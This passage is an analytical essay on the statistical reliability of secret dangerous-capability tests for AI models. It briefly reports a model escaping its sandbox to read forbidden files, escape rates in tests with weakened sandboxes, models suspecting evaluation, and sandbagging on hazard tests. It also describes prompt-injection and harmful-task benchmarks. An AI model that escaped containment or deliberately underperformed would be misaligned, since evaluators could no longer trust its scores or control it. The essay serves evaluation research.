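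For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, reasoning that the stricter figure better represents the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. This is plausible, since one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol. But Claude Mythos Preview later averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old threshold, though only by an amount well within chance.

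Anthropic used a different kind of threshold when ten biologists used Claude Mythos Preview to construct catastrophic scenarios. It would have considered the result notable if even one participant had produced a plan that graders judged credible and substantially improved by the model, and that was clearly better than earlier models' results. No participant produced such a plan. The chance of at least one success depends heavily on the number of participants. If each had a 5% chance of success, that chance would be 40% with ten people and 64% with twenty. Such a threshold should therefore specify how many people will take part.

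### Control groups, participants and blind grading

Reusing an old control group reduces the number of specialists who have to be recruited, and they are scarce. An older group may also be closer to the intended baseline, because Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. A control group recruited today would be using a different internet, which may include search results written by AI.

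A control group reused from an earlier trial may have worked under different conditions. People in the Claude Opus 4.5 trial had four days, while those in the earlier trial of Claude Opus 4 had two. Anthropic noticed that the newer control group scored higher and compared each model with its own control group. Dividing the reported scores by the ratios gives control averages of about 0.34 for the newer group and 0.27 for the older one. If Anthropic had reused the older group, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 would have been 2.4 instead of 1.97, above the threshold of 2. Reusing a control group also repeats its sampling error in every later comparison, so if its members happened to be unusually weak, every new model will seem more helpful than it is.

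A new control group can also be unusually weak or strong by chance. In a trial of creative biology, Anthropic split 20 biologists between a group with a model and a control group. If six of the 20 had especially relevant experience and the groups were equal in size, a random split would put at least five of those six in the same group about 14% of the time. A developer can reduce this risk by pairing people with similar experience and randomly choosing one from each pair to use the model. It can also give everyone a short test beforehand and adjust for the results. If scores on the short test correlate at 0.7 with final scores, the adjustment removes about half the variance between people, which improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants.

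In the same trial, Anthropic found that people with a model scored about twice as high as the control group, and that the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly. Because the groups had only about ten people each, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two models are equally helpful.

Hong and colleagues gave participants secret identification codes and mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors and analysts would not know who belonged to which. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for one task by a factor of five. They did not yet know which results came from which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

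Blinding is harder with written plans, because graders may recognize a model's writing style. In its description of the planning trial, Anthropic doesn't state whether Deloitte's graders knew which group had written each plan. A developer can ask participants to fill in a standard template, and afterwards ask graders to guess who had access to a model. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the grading was not truly blind.

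Participants inevitably know whether they have a model, and those without one may try less hard or use one secretly. Hong and colleagues found similar reported effort in both groups. Four of the 76 people without models admitted occasional use of AI tools, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Anthropic's control group for Claude Mythos Preview had six people. In a group that small, even one person using AI tools could noticeably reduce the measured uplift.

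## Keeping scores comparable and checkable when the tasks are secret

The developer in the invented example wants to keep using its secret test as new models arrive. Its 40 tasks will eventually leak or become too easy, and once it replaces them, the new scores may not be comparable to the old ones. Outsiders who can't see the tasks will also want assurance that the scores are right.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

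Secrecy keeps hazardous details from spreading and makes the tasks less likely to end up in a model's training data. A test built from public material loses that second protection, but it can be much larger. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which models look for 1,829 publicly known software flaws. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. If the flaws are independent, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, but the model may have read about some of them in training.

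When a test is secret, outsiders can't re-mark the answers, look for flawed tasks or rerun the test. Flawed tasks are common enough for this to matter. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that scores on several public biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggested that the benchmarks contained errors. Anyone can investigate such a plateau when the questions are public.

Suppose four of the 40 secret tasks have a faulty answer key that marks every correct answer wrong. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks would then pass only about 54%, which is below the alarm line, and readers of the system card would have no way to notice the error.

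### How a secret test wears out

A test can lose its value through repeated use even if it stays secret. Anthropic generally tests several versions of a model during training. Suppose a developer runs its 40-task test once on each of ten equally dangerous versions and releases the one with the lowest score. With the run-to-run SD of 5 points used earlier, that score would be about 8 points too low on average. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have tested many variants of a model to do well on ordinary benchmarks, and warn that something similar could happen with safety tests.

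Tasks can also leak through staff, graders or stored records, and sometimes the model itself can reach them. During outside testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files it was not meant to access. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Anthropic has also tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of these could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. These rates don't apply to ordinary tests, but they are a good reason to keep the answer key on another machine. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model can submit its predictions only once, to a server run by Dyno Therapeutics.

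A test also becomes less useful as it saturates, meaning that models score close to the maximum. If two models have true pass rates of 95% and 99%, their expected scores on 40 tasks differ by less than two tasks, although the first fails five times as often as the second. Scores near zero have the same problem. Parts of a test can saturate before the whole does. On Anthropic's DNA design test, every model got the maximum on two of the five grading criteria, so only the other three separated them.

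A high score on a saturated test may also stop serving as a warning. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to be saturated and partly because its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but if developers discount high scores on saturated tests, they need to replace those tests before a model reaches that range.

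When automated tests saturate, verdicts depend more on people's judgement. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the verdict in this area in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if the 16 were a random sample of staff and had all given the same answer, up to 17% of staff could have disagreed.

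Newer models may also respond differently to being tested. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did. If such suspicion affects a model's effort, equal scores from an old model and a new one may not reflect equal capability.

### Replacing tasks without losing the scale

New tasks are rarely exactly as hard as the ones they replace. Difficulty also changes in real bug hunting. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs. A later, more capable model could therefore find fewer bugs than an earlier one.

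Educational testers deal with this by linking the old test to the new one. For a hazard test, the procedure would be:

1. Keep a common core of old tasks in the new set. The core should consist of whole families and cover the same topics and levels of difficulty as the full test.
2. Run both complete sets on several earlier models, with the same settings, graders and scoring rules.
3. Estimate how much the scores shift from the old set to the new one.
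4. Convert the alarm line to the new set and record it before testing the next model.
5. Include the uncertainty of the shift in every converted score.

The core also helps detect leaks. If a new model does unusually well on the core but not on the fresh tasks, and earlier models show no such gap, the core tasks may have leaked. With just 12 core tasks, though, this check would reveal only a large advantage.

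#### A harder set that looks like a weaker model

Suppose the developer writes 40 new tasks and tests its next model on them. The model passes 18, or 45%. Its predecessor passed 20 of the old tasks, so capability seems to have fallen by five points. Under the exact test described earlier, 18 passes would rule out a true pass rate of 60%.

The developer then runs three earlier models on both sets:

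| Model | Old set | New set | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 14 (35%) | 7 (17.5%) | −17.5 points |
| Second oldest | 17 (42.5%) | 13 (32.5%) | −10 points |
| Predecessor | 20 (50%) | 11 (27.5%) | −22.5 points |

The new set is 16.7 points harder on average, so a score of 45% on it corresponds to about 62% on the old set, and the alarm line of 60% becomes about 43%. The next model passed seven more of the new tasks than its predecessor did, so it hasn't become weaker, and its converted score is just above the alarm line.

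The three shifts have an SD of 6.3 points, so their average has a standard error of 6.3 / √3, or about 3.6 points. The model's own score has a standard error of 7.9 points if the tasks are independent. Together they give:

standard error of the converted score = √(7.9² + 3.6²) ≈ 8.7 points

The 95% interval is about 45% to 79%, so the verdict is undetermined, whereas the unconverted score would have cleared the model. The interval is still somewhat too narrow because the shift is estimated from only three models. With the multiplier of 4.3 for three observations, the interval for the shift alone runs from −32 to −1 points.

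Anthropic's update of the VCT allows a similar link because two models have scores on both versions. One model's score fell by 4 points and the other's rose by 3. The average shift is close to zero, but two models are too few to show how the update would affect a third. This uncertainty has little effect on Anthropic's use of the test, since both models score more than 30 points above the 22.1% threshold for a notable result. But on the long virology task where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80, a shift of 0.02 could have changed the outcome.

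#### Making the link more precise

Repeated runs are an easy way to improve the link because they don't require new tasks. Chance alone gives a model's shift an SD of about 7 points with one run of each set, but only about 3 points with five runs of each. The developer needs access to the older models, so it should keep them available for testing after it withdraws them from sale.

A percentage-point shift in scores between an old test and its replacement applies only to models of roughly similar ability. If the shift is constant in log-odds, a replacement that lowers one model's score from 50% to 33% would lower another's from 95% to only about 90%. Developers should therefore replace a test while models still score near the middle of the scale, and use log-odds if they have to convert more extreme scores.

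Errors accumulate when each task set links only to the one before it. After four replacements with a linking error of 3.6 points each, the total error is 3.6 × √4, or 7.2 points, almost as large as the error of a single 40-task score. Keeping the original tasks and running some later models on them avoids most of this accumulation.

Comparisons between successive models can drift in the same way. Anthropic based its verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 partly on finding that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which had itself shown modest gains over Mythos 5. If each of five new models were 5 points more capable than the last, a small test would probably miss every step, but the total rise would be 25 points. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's biological verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that its method would detect a decisive change in advance. Comparing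 every new model with one fixed older model, as well as with its predecessor, would make a slow rise easier to see.

### What a developer can publish without the tasks

Most of the information that readers need to judge a score's reliability would give no help to someone planning an attack. A developer can publish:

- the number of tasks, families and task writers, and how many drafts it discarded and why
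- the model version, the settings and the number of runs per task
- the number of graders, their agreement before any discussion, and how many answers they disputed
- the score and its interval, and whether the interval covers other tasks or only other runs
- the alarm line, the date it was set and any conversion from an earlier set
- anonymous results for each task.

Anonymous results are the most useful item on this list. For the invented example, they would be a table of 40 rows, each with a random code for the task, another for its family, the two experts' blind marks and the settled mark. Readers could use it to recalculate the experts' kappa, the range from 18 to 26 passes and the effect of families on the interval. If the developer kept the same codes for its next model, readers could also compare the two models task by task.

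Publishing the table carries some risk, because a reader who could guess what a code stood for would learn which kind of task the model does best. Random codes and a shuffled order make guessing difficult. A developer that still considers the table too sensitive can give it to an outside reviewer and publish only the summary figures.

#### A fingerprint of the test

A developer can also prove later that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. It puts the tasks, answer keys, rubrics, scoring rules and alarm line into one file and runs a cryptographic hash function on it. SHA-256, a common choice, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

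The developer publishes the file's hash before it tests the model. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise someone could check a guess about its contents by hashing the guess. A separate hash for each task, with its own random number, would let the developer show which tasks it kept in the common core without revealing their contents.

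A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed. The tasks may still be bad, and a dishonest developer could publish fingerprints of several tests and later report only the most convenient result. The developer therefore needs to say in advance how many tests it will run, and report the results of all of them.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM lists what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They had five people score two published reports with a near-final version, to check whether different readers would apply it consistently. Version 1 has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each it meets in full and half a point for each it meets in part.

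These are the criteria that bear most directly on reliability:

| Subject | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | Number of items the model attempted | Size of the original test, if larger, and how the developer chose the subset |
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it | Whether anyone checked its quality, and how |
| Expert graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number of graders and how the developer recruited them |
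| Grading process | Content of the instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item, and how they settled disputes |
| Agreement between experts | Whether it was high | A statistic such as kappa or alpha |
| Model used as a grader | Whether anyone validated it | A statistic for agreement, and how much of the test it covers |
| Model's score | An interval or standard error | Number of runs |
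| Human baseline | Average human score | An interval, and any differences from the model's test |
| Meaning of the score | Whether it is strong evidence about the capability | Scores that would rule the capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them beforehand |

The report itself has to contain this information, so citing an earlier paper or system card isn't enough. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Some of the standard's authors work for METR and SecureBio, which do this kind of outside assessment and could benefit from more demand for it. The recommendation is still reasonable, because readers can't see the tasks and have to rely on someone with access to them.

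The standard covers how well a developer reports a test, so a badly flawed test can still earn full marks, as McCaslin and colleagues state. Another weakness is that the criterion on uncertainty doesn't specify which sources of uncertainty the interval should include. Their model answer gives a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with an SD of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. With that SD, an interval that included only the variation between runs would be almost exactly the same. If the variances from the 40-task example applied to their 48-question sample test, an interval that also allowed for the choice of questions would run from about 36% to 59%.

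The criterion on test size has a similar gap, since it includes the number of items but not the number of families. Version 1 also covers only benchmarks. Developers can use many of its criteria for expert red teaming and uplift trials, but McCaslin and colleagues don't consider them sufficient for those methods. Verdicts about the most capable models now depend largely on these two methods.

### What developers disclose

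Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 gives a lot of detail about some tests and little about others:

| Test | Tasks | Attempts or people | Result that would be notable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 2 | Not in the text | Score above 0.80 |
| VCT | Not in the text | Average of all trials | Matching the experts' average of 0.221 |
| DNA design | 10 targets | Average of all trials | Success on all 10 targets with at least one method |
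| RNA design | 1 | 8 attempts, compared with 57 people | Beating three-quarters of the people, or the best one |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | 1,000 sequences | 8 attempts in each of 5 conditions | Beating a simple use of a public protein model |
| Expert red teaming | Open-ended | 3 chemists, and biologists whose number isn't in the text | Not stated |
| Tabletop exercise | 1 scenario | 5 teams | Not stated |

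For the virus-shell test, Anthropic plots every attempt, which shows the variation between runs better than an average would. Its plots of individual RNA attempts leave out any that scored below the human median, so readers may not see all eight results for a model. Anthropic also began reporting two new measures for the RNA test because they separate recent models better, but it kept the old ones for its notable-result lines. Keeping the old measures is good practice because readers can still compare the new model with earlier ones.

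The card plots each expert's red-team rating but gives no statistic for agreement between the experts. It refers readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of three automated tests, and such references would not earn credit under STREAM. The tests that most influence the verdict on novel weapons are the ones without a stated threshold.

According to the card, the expert red-teamers generally tested an earlier version of the model, without the usual safety training, rather than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat more severe weaknesses than the final model. If so, the tests would make the released model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

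OpenAI's disclosures are uneven too. It gave an indicative threshold for one of the eight chemical and biological tests used for its biology model, but had not yet decided what score would be worrying on its simulated laboratory project. Google DeepMind had published no risk thresholds for particular tests by mid-2025, but it has released several models since then, so its practice may have changed.

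Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks signatories to evaluate their most capable models with scientific rigour, which includes reproducibility as well as internal and external validity. It also asks them to have independent outside evaluators test each model, with exceptions such as models similar to one already shown to be safe. Signatories send their full report to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The code sets no minimum number of tasks, runs or graders, so the AI Office has to judge whether a small secret test is reproducible enough.

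### The outside critique of the Mythos 5.1 verdict

Outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and accepted Anthropic's verdict that the model did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. They mainly objected that the verdict depended too much on slow, subjective assessments by a few experts. They also noted that Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for this threshold since at least 28 May.

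The card supports the complaint about numbers. In the tabletop exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

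Five teams are too few to establish this. If all five were equally good, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten. Even that result would therefore not have been significant at the 5% level, so the exercise could hardly have shown that specialists still had an advantage. This matters for CB-2, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists.

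The reviewers were most concerned that no third party had assessed the model's chemical and biological capabilities before release, although outside organisations had examined it for other risks. Dyno Therapeutics did grade the RNA task, Frontier Design Group helped to run the tabletop exercise, and independent experts graded the teams' plans, but each of them saw only one part of the evidence. The reviewers wanted someone outside Anthropic to see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion about the overall risk, as SecureBio had done for an earlier risk report.

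Anthropic's next release partly met these criticisms, though perhaps not in response to them. For Mythos 5.2, the exercise had two scenarios, and 16 participants gave their views on each. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The increase is hard to interpret unless the scenarios, teams and graders were comparable. thezvi also asks what higher number would have led Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed. Without an answer, a larger exercise can make the figures more precise without making the verdict more precise.

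The UK AI Security Institute, METR and an organisation that Help Net Security calls Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. This is more outside involvement, but it doesn't show whether anyone independently checked the verdict on chemical and biological weapons.

### Outside reviews, reruns and shared private tests

An outside review of the developer's evidence is the easiest remedy to arrange, since the reviewer needs access to documents but not to the model. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, which concerned automated AI research and not weapons, used a supplementary document that the public has not seen. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended that readers use the first. Publishing both lets readers see what changed after the developer had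 a chance to respond.

Such a reviewer can still disagree with the developer. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, partly because the company's progress had not shown a sustained twofold speed-up due to AI. According to thezvi, METR later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. This estimate refers to a newer internal model, not to Mythos 5.2, but it leaves open whether the speed-up had reached twofold. Without it, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's own judgement on that question.

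A full rerun tests more of the developer's work, because outsiders run the tasks themselves and use their own graders. It can reveal a faulty setup, a lenient grader or a favourable choice of runs. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which in the 40-task example leaves a standard error of about 6 points however many times the test is repeated. If a rerun would take too long, an outside expert could mark the 40 stored answers again without access to the model. This would check the grading, the part of the score that depends most on individual judgement.

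Lack of time is a serious obstacle to both. Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. McCaslin and colleagues observe that evaluators already work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. A developer could reduce the pressure by giving reviewers the tasks, rubrics and earlier results well before the new model is ready, so that they then have only the new answers to check.

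A private test shared by several developers would also prevent them from choosing tasks that suit their own models. An independent body would write the tasks, keep them secret and run them on every developer's models under the same settings, so scores from different companies would be comparable. If five developers each paid for 40 tasks, the shared test would have 200. The standard error of a score near 50% would then fall from 7.9 to about 3.5 percentage points, assuming the tasks were statistically independent.

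The main objection to a shared test is that one leak would spoil it for everyone, a faulty answer key would mislead every developer in the same way, and frequent use would make the tasks less useful sooner. A tester who runs the tasks through a developer's own service also sends that developer every question, so the two need either an agreement not to store the questions or a machine whose data the developer can't read.

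The independent body could limit the damage by keeping some tasks in reserve and comparing scores on used and unused ones. With 40 of each, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so only a leak that raised scores by more than 20 points would stand out clearly. Developers would also have good reason to keep their own private tests, because tests written by other specialists might reveal a danger that the shared tasks missed.

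## Why a claim about weapons-relevant capability needs a reliable score first

Suppose an outside body reruns the invented 40-task test, marks the answers again and confirms the score of 20. The developer still has to explain why passing such tasks shows anything about helping to make a weapon. That is a question of construct validity, but the answer depends on reliability. The argument has four premises:

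1. Nobody can check a hazard test against real attacks, because there are few or none to check it against.
2. Support for the test therefore has to come from patterns in its scores, such as agreement with related tests and differences between groups that ought to differ.
3. Random error weakens those patterns, and chance can create false ones.
4. A developer that doesn't know how much of a score is error can't tell whether a pattern, or the lack of one, counts for or against its claim.

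If the premises hold, the developer has to establish reliability before it can argue for validity.

The first premise is true of hazard tests but not of most examinations. A university can compare entrance scores with the grades its students later earn, but there is no such record of biological attacks carried out with a model's help. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests that even after a real attack, investigators would struggle to prove that the model made the difference, because the first attackers would probably be people who were almost capable already. The premise is weaker for cyberattacks, which are common enough that investigators can sometimes learn which tools the attackers used.

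To support the second premise, a virology test should agree more closely with other tests of laboratory biology than with a test of law, and it should separate people or models that differ in the relevant skill. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Chinese version of the modified Fresno test* describes a check of this second kind, which compared experts in evidence-based practice with novices on an examination for physical therapists. A hazard tester could compare virologists with students, or a model trained on biology papers with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

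Evidence for a claim about capability can come from patterns in scores or from experts, who judge whether the tasks resemble the real work, as they did for the physical therapists' examination. But the experts' judgement is of little use if another panel would have judged the same tasks differently, so this evidence depends on reliability too.

### How noise weakens a pattern

The third premise has an exact form, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). In the true-score model, random errors don't make two tests' scores rise and fall together, but they do spread out the scores on each test. A correlation compares the shared movement with the total spread, so it shrinks:

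observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

This shrinkage is called attenuation. Suppose a developer compares its hazard test with an established virology test. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.40, or about 0.57. Quite different situations can produce the same figure:

| True correlation | Reliability of the hazard test | Reliability of the other test | Observed correlation |
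|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

In the first two rows, the developer is right about what its test measures, but the test is noisy. In the last row, the test is highly reliable but measures something only moderately related to virology. A weak correlation may therefore result from an unreliable test or from a mistaken theory of what the test measures, and a reader needs the reliabilities to judge which is more likely.

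An unreliable test also shrinks the measured difference between groups. If virologists truly outscore students by 1.5 standard deviations, a test with a reliability of 0.5 within each group reduces the measured gap to about 1.1. The developer then needs about 14 people per group instead of seven to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The formula assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. If the same lenient grader marks both, or a fault in one hosting service lowers some models' scores on both, the errors will be correlated and the tests will agree more than they should.

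Chance can also produce a correlation between tests when few models are compared. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited several safety tests for AI agents. On seven models, two of the tests had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least +0.5 or at most −0.5. Even perfectly reliable scores would not have prevented this, because it was caused by the small number of models.

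### Correcting for noise with few models

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula gives an estimate of the true one. In the example, 0.57 / 0.63 recovers the 0.9. But the calculation treats the correlation and both reliabilities as known, when a developer has only rough estimates of them. If the developer estimated the hazard test's reliability at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.76. If the estimate were 0.3, it would be 1.16, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

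Correcting a correlation for unreliability can give an impossible value above 1, even in a large sample. Jonas Moss's *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) gives an example from a study of 488 schoolchildren. Two questionnaires about how the children saw themselves had a correlation of 0.57 and reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation was 1.03. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1, so the questionnaires may have measured the same thing or somewhat different things.

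With fewer cases, the interval can be very wide. If the observed correlation across 100 cases is 0.20 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.996. The usual method gives a narrower interval because it ignores the uncertainty in the reliabilities. In Jonas Moss's simulations, the usual method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time on average, and they performed worst in samples below 200.

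The smallest simulated sample had 50 cases, far more than the number of models that have taken most secret tests. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.57 has an interval of roughly −0.63 to 0.97. The correction, dividing by 0.63, would widen that interval to cover the whole possible range. A developer with so few models would do better to report the observed correlation and both reliabilities, and accept that it can't yet say how closely the tests are related.

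A corrected correlation also describes an ideal test that the developer doesn't have. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's cautions that the correction does not improve the measures and cannot replace precise measurement. Even if the corrected correlation is 0.9, the next model's score on the hazard test will be as noisy as before.

### Four objections

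#### One success can prove a capability

If a model breaks into a test network and the logs confirm it, no reliability coefficient is needed to show that it can. Barnett and Thiergart accept such a success as conclusive and argue that security measures must at least guard against what a model has already done. A claim that a model did something once is an exception to the four premises, because they concern claims that depend on patterns across scores.

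But even a claim about a single success depends on reliable grading, because someone has to verify that success. A computer can confirm a break-in, but a dangerous laboratory plan can be judged only by the opinion of the experts who read it. At the earlier rate of 3% wrong passes, a model that can't do any of the 40 tasks would have a 70% chance of at least one pass. Requiring a second expert, whose mistakes are independent, to confirm each pass would lower that chance to about 3.5%.

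As with the simulated network, one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed or how it would do elsewhere, so the exception doesn't apply to thresholds set as pass rates.

#### Similar tasks can make a test look reliable

A developer can raise a test's reliability coefficient by writing 40 versions of nearly the same task. Models that pass one will tend to pass the rest, so the scores will be consistent, but the test will measure a narrower skill.

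Educational testers have faced this temptation before. In 1941 the US College Entrance Examination Board dropped its essay examinations, officially as part of the war effort. *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (O'Neill, 2024) reports that the Board had already found the SAT, a multiple-choice test, far more reliable and efficient. But without the essays, students no longer had to write anything. Essays returned to favour in the 1960s, after researchers developed a more reliable way of scoring them.

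Narrowing a test to fewer skills can make it a worse measure of a broad capability, even if its scores become more reliable. Suppose a dangerous project requires five skills, models' abilities in any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, and the developer wants to measure the average of all five. Without measurement error, scores on a test of one skill would have a correlation of 0.77 with that average. With a reliability of 0.95, the correlation would be about 0.76. A test that covered all five skills with a reliability of only 0.80 would have a higher correlation with the average, √0.80, or about 0.89.

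If the broad test's reliability dropped to 0.50, its correlation would fall to 0.71, below that of the narrow test. The objection is therefore a reason not to maximise reliability at the expense of coverage, but developers still can't ignore reliability. They should first decide what the tasks have to cover, then estimate reliability across task families that differ as much as the real problems do. If the result is too low, they can add families.

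#### Experts may not need standardized scores

In 1994 the measurement theorist Pamela Moss published "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" One of her main examples was the portfolio, a collection of a student's work. Students may have done different tasks from one another, and readers of their portfolios may agree less often than important decisions usually require. Standardizing the tasks would improve agreement, but some kinds of intellectual work don't fit a standard task.

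O'Neill describes Moss's alternative, in which the readers who know the context best study all of a student's work together and debate what it shows. They may start from different interpretations and change their minds before reaching a decision by consensus or compromise. Moss feared that procedures designed to make readers interchangeable would exclude the knowledge that made them worth consulting, but she did not want to abandon reliability altogether.

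Her argument applies well to the tests that now matter most. In expert red teaming, each specialist has a different conversation with the model, much as each student has a different portfolio. Anthropic's judgments about novel weapons also combine results from several exercises that no single score could summarize.

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that whether validity is possible without reliability depends on what "reliability" means. Validity requires credible evidence for the intended conclusion, but not particular statistics such as correlations between raters. A panel that uncritically accepts misleading evidence may happen to be right, but its conclusion would not be valid.

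Mislevy's answer is persuasive, because even after a group of experts debates a verdict, other experts might have reached a different one. Relying on experts doesn't have to make decisions less consistent. O'Neill reports that one system for placing college students in writing courses relied on teachers who had recently taught those courses, and that its decisions were more reliable than conventional scoring.

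Medical educators are having a similar debate about committees that decide whether trainee doctors are competent. Ryan, Touchie and colleagues (2026), in *Validity in the Era of Competency-Based Health Professions Education*, accept that supervisors may disagree for good reasons, since each sees a different side of a trainee's work. But they cite evidence that many committees lack formal training, rely on anecdotes and judge trainees against one another instead of against the required standard. Statistics can show how much of the variation comes from the raters, but not whether their differences reflect insight or bias. They discuss measuring the reliability of the committee's decision instead of each rater's marks, but question whether committees can achieve that reliability.

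A developer could check reliability by giving the same evidence to two expert panels that don't confer. Agreement on one model would mean little, because two panels guessing at random between "crossed" and "not crossed" would agree half the time. They would agree on five models in a row only about 3% of the time. The five should include borderline cases, since any two panels could agree about plainly harmless models.

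#### The choice of models can inflate the coefficient

Adding a few very weak models can raise a test's reliability coefficient, just as limiting the test to the newest models lowered it from 0.9 to 0.38 in an earlier example. If the second test has a reliability of 0.8 in both groups, the highest correlation a developer could expect to observe between the two tests falls from 0.85 to 0.55 with only the newest models.

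Testing models that differ widely in ability can also create false support for a test's validity. New models are better than old ones at almost everything, so scores on a virology test and a law test will probably correlate if the group includes models from 2023 and 2026. A developer could make its test look both reliable and valid by choosing a group with a wide range of ability.

This is a good reason to distrust a reliability coefficient reported without a list of the models it was calculated from. The attenuation formula still works if the correlation and both reliabilities come from the same group of models, and that group should resemble the model under review. The standard error in points is still the better guide for judging whether a model crosses a fixed threshold.

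### Reliable scores that mislead

Suppose a model refuses all 40 tasks. It scores zero on every run, the graders agree on every answer, and the usual formula gives an upper limit of about 7% on its true pass rate. The score is highly repeatable, but it measures the model's willingness to help rather than its capability. Someone who found a way round the refusals might get far more from the model.

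A model can produce an equally stable low score by recognising the test and deliberately doing worse, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio considers this problem unsolved and warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on a test of dangerous capabilities while the underlying capabilities kept growing. One proposed remedy is to train the model further until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of correct answers, such as known software flaws, but not for skills that no person has.

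A model that refuses biological questions will do badly on several biology tests, so the tests will agree with one another even if they all understate what it can do. Pairing each hazardous task with a harmless one that requires the same skills is more informative. If a model passes 30 of 40 harmless tasks and only five of the 40 hazardous ones, chance can't explain the gap. Either the model is withholding help or the hazardous tasks are harder than their designers thought. This check would miss a model that held back on both kinds of task.

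#### The agent-safety audit

Wang and colleagues found high consistency in tests whose interpretation was doubtful. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark had complete results for only five models, so the main comparisons use the other three. In R-Judge, a model decides whether an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the information it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

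To measure split-half consistency, the researchers randomly divided each test's items into two halves and correlated the models' scores on the two halves. They did this 50 times, averaged the correlations, and adjusted the average to the length of the full test. To measure rank stability, they drew new sets of items from the originals, with repeats allowed, and checked how closely the models' new rankings matched the original ranking.

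| Test | Items | Split-half consistency | Rank stability | Chance that a top-quarter model stays there |
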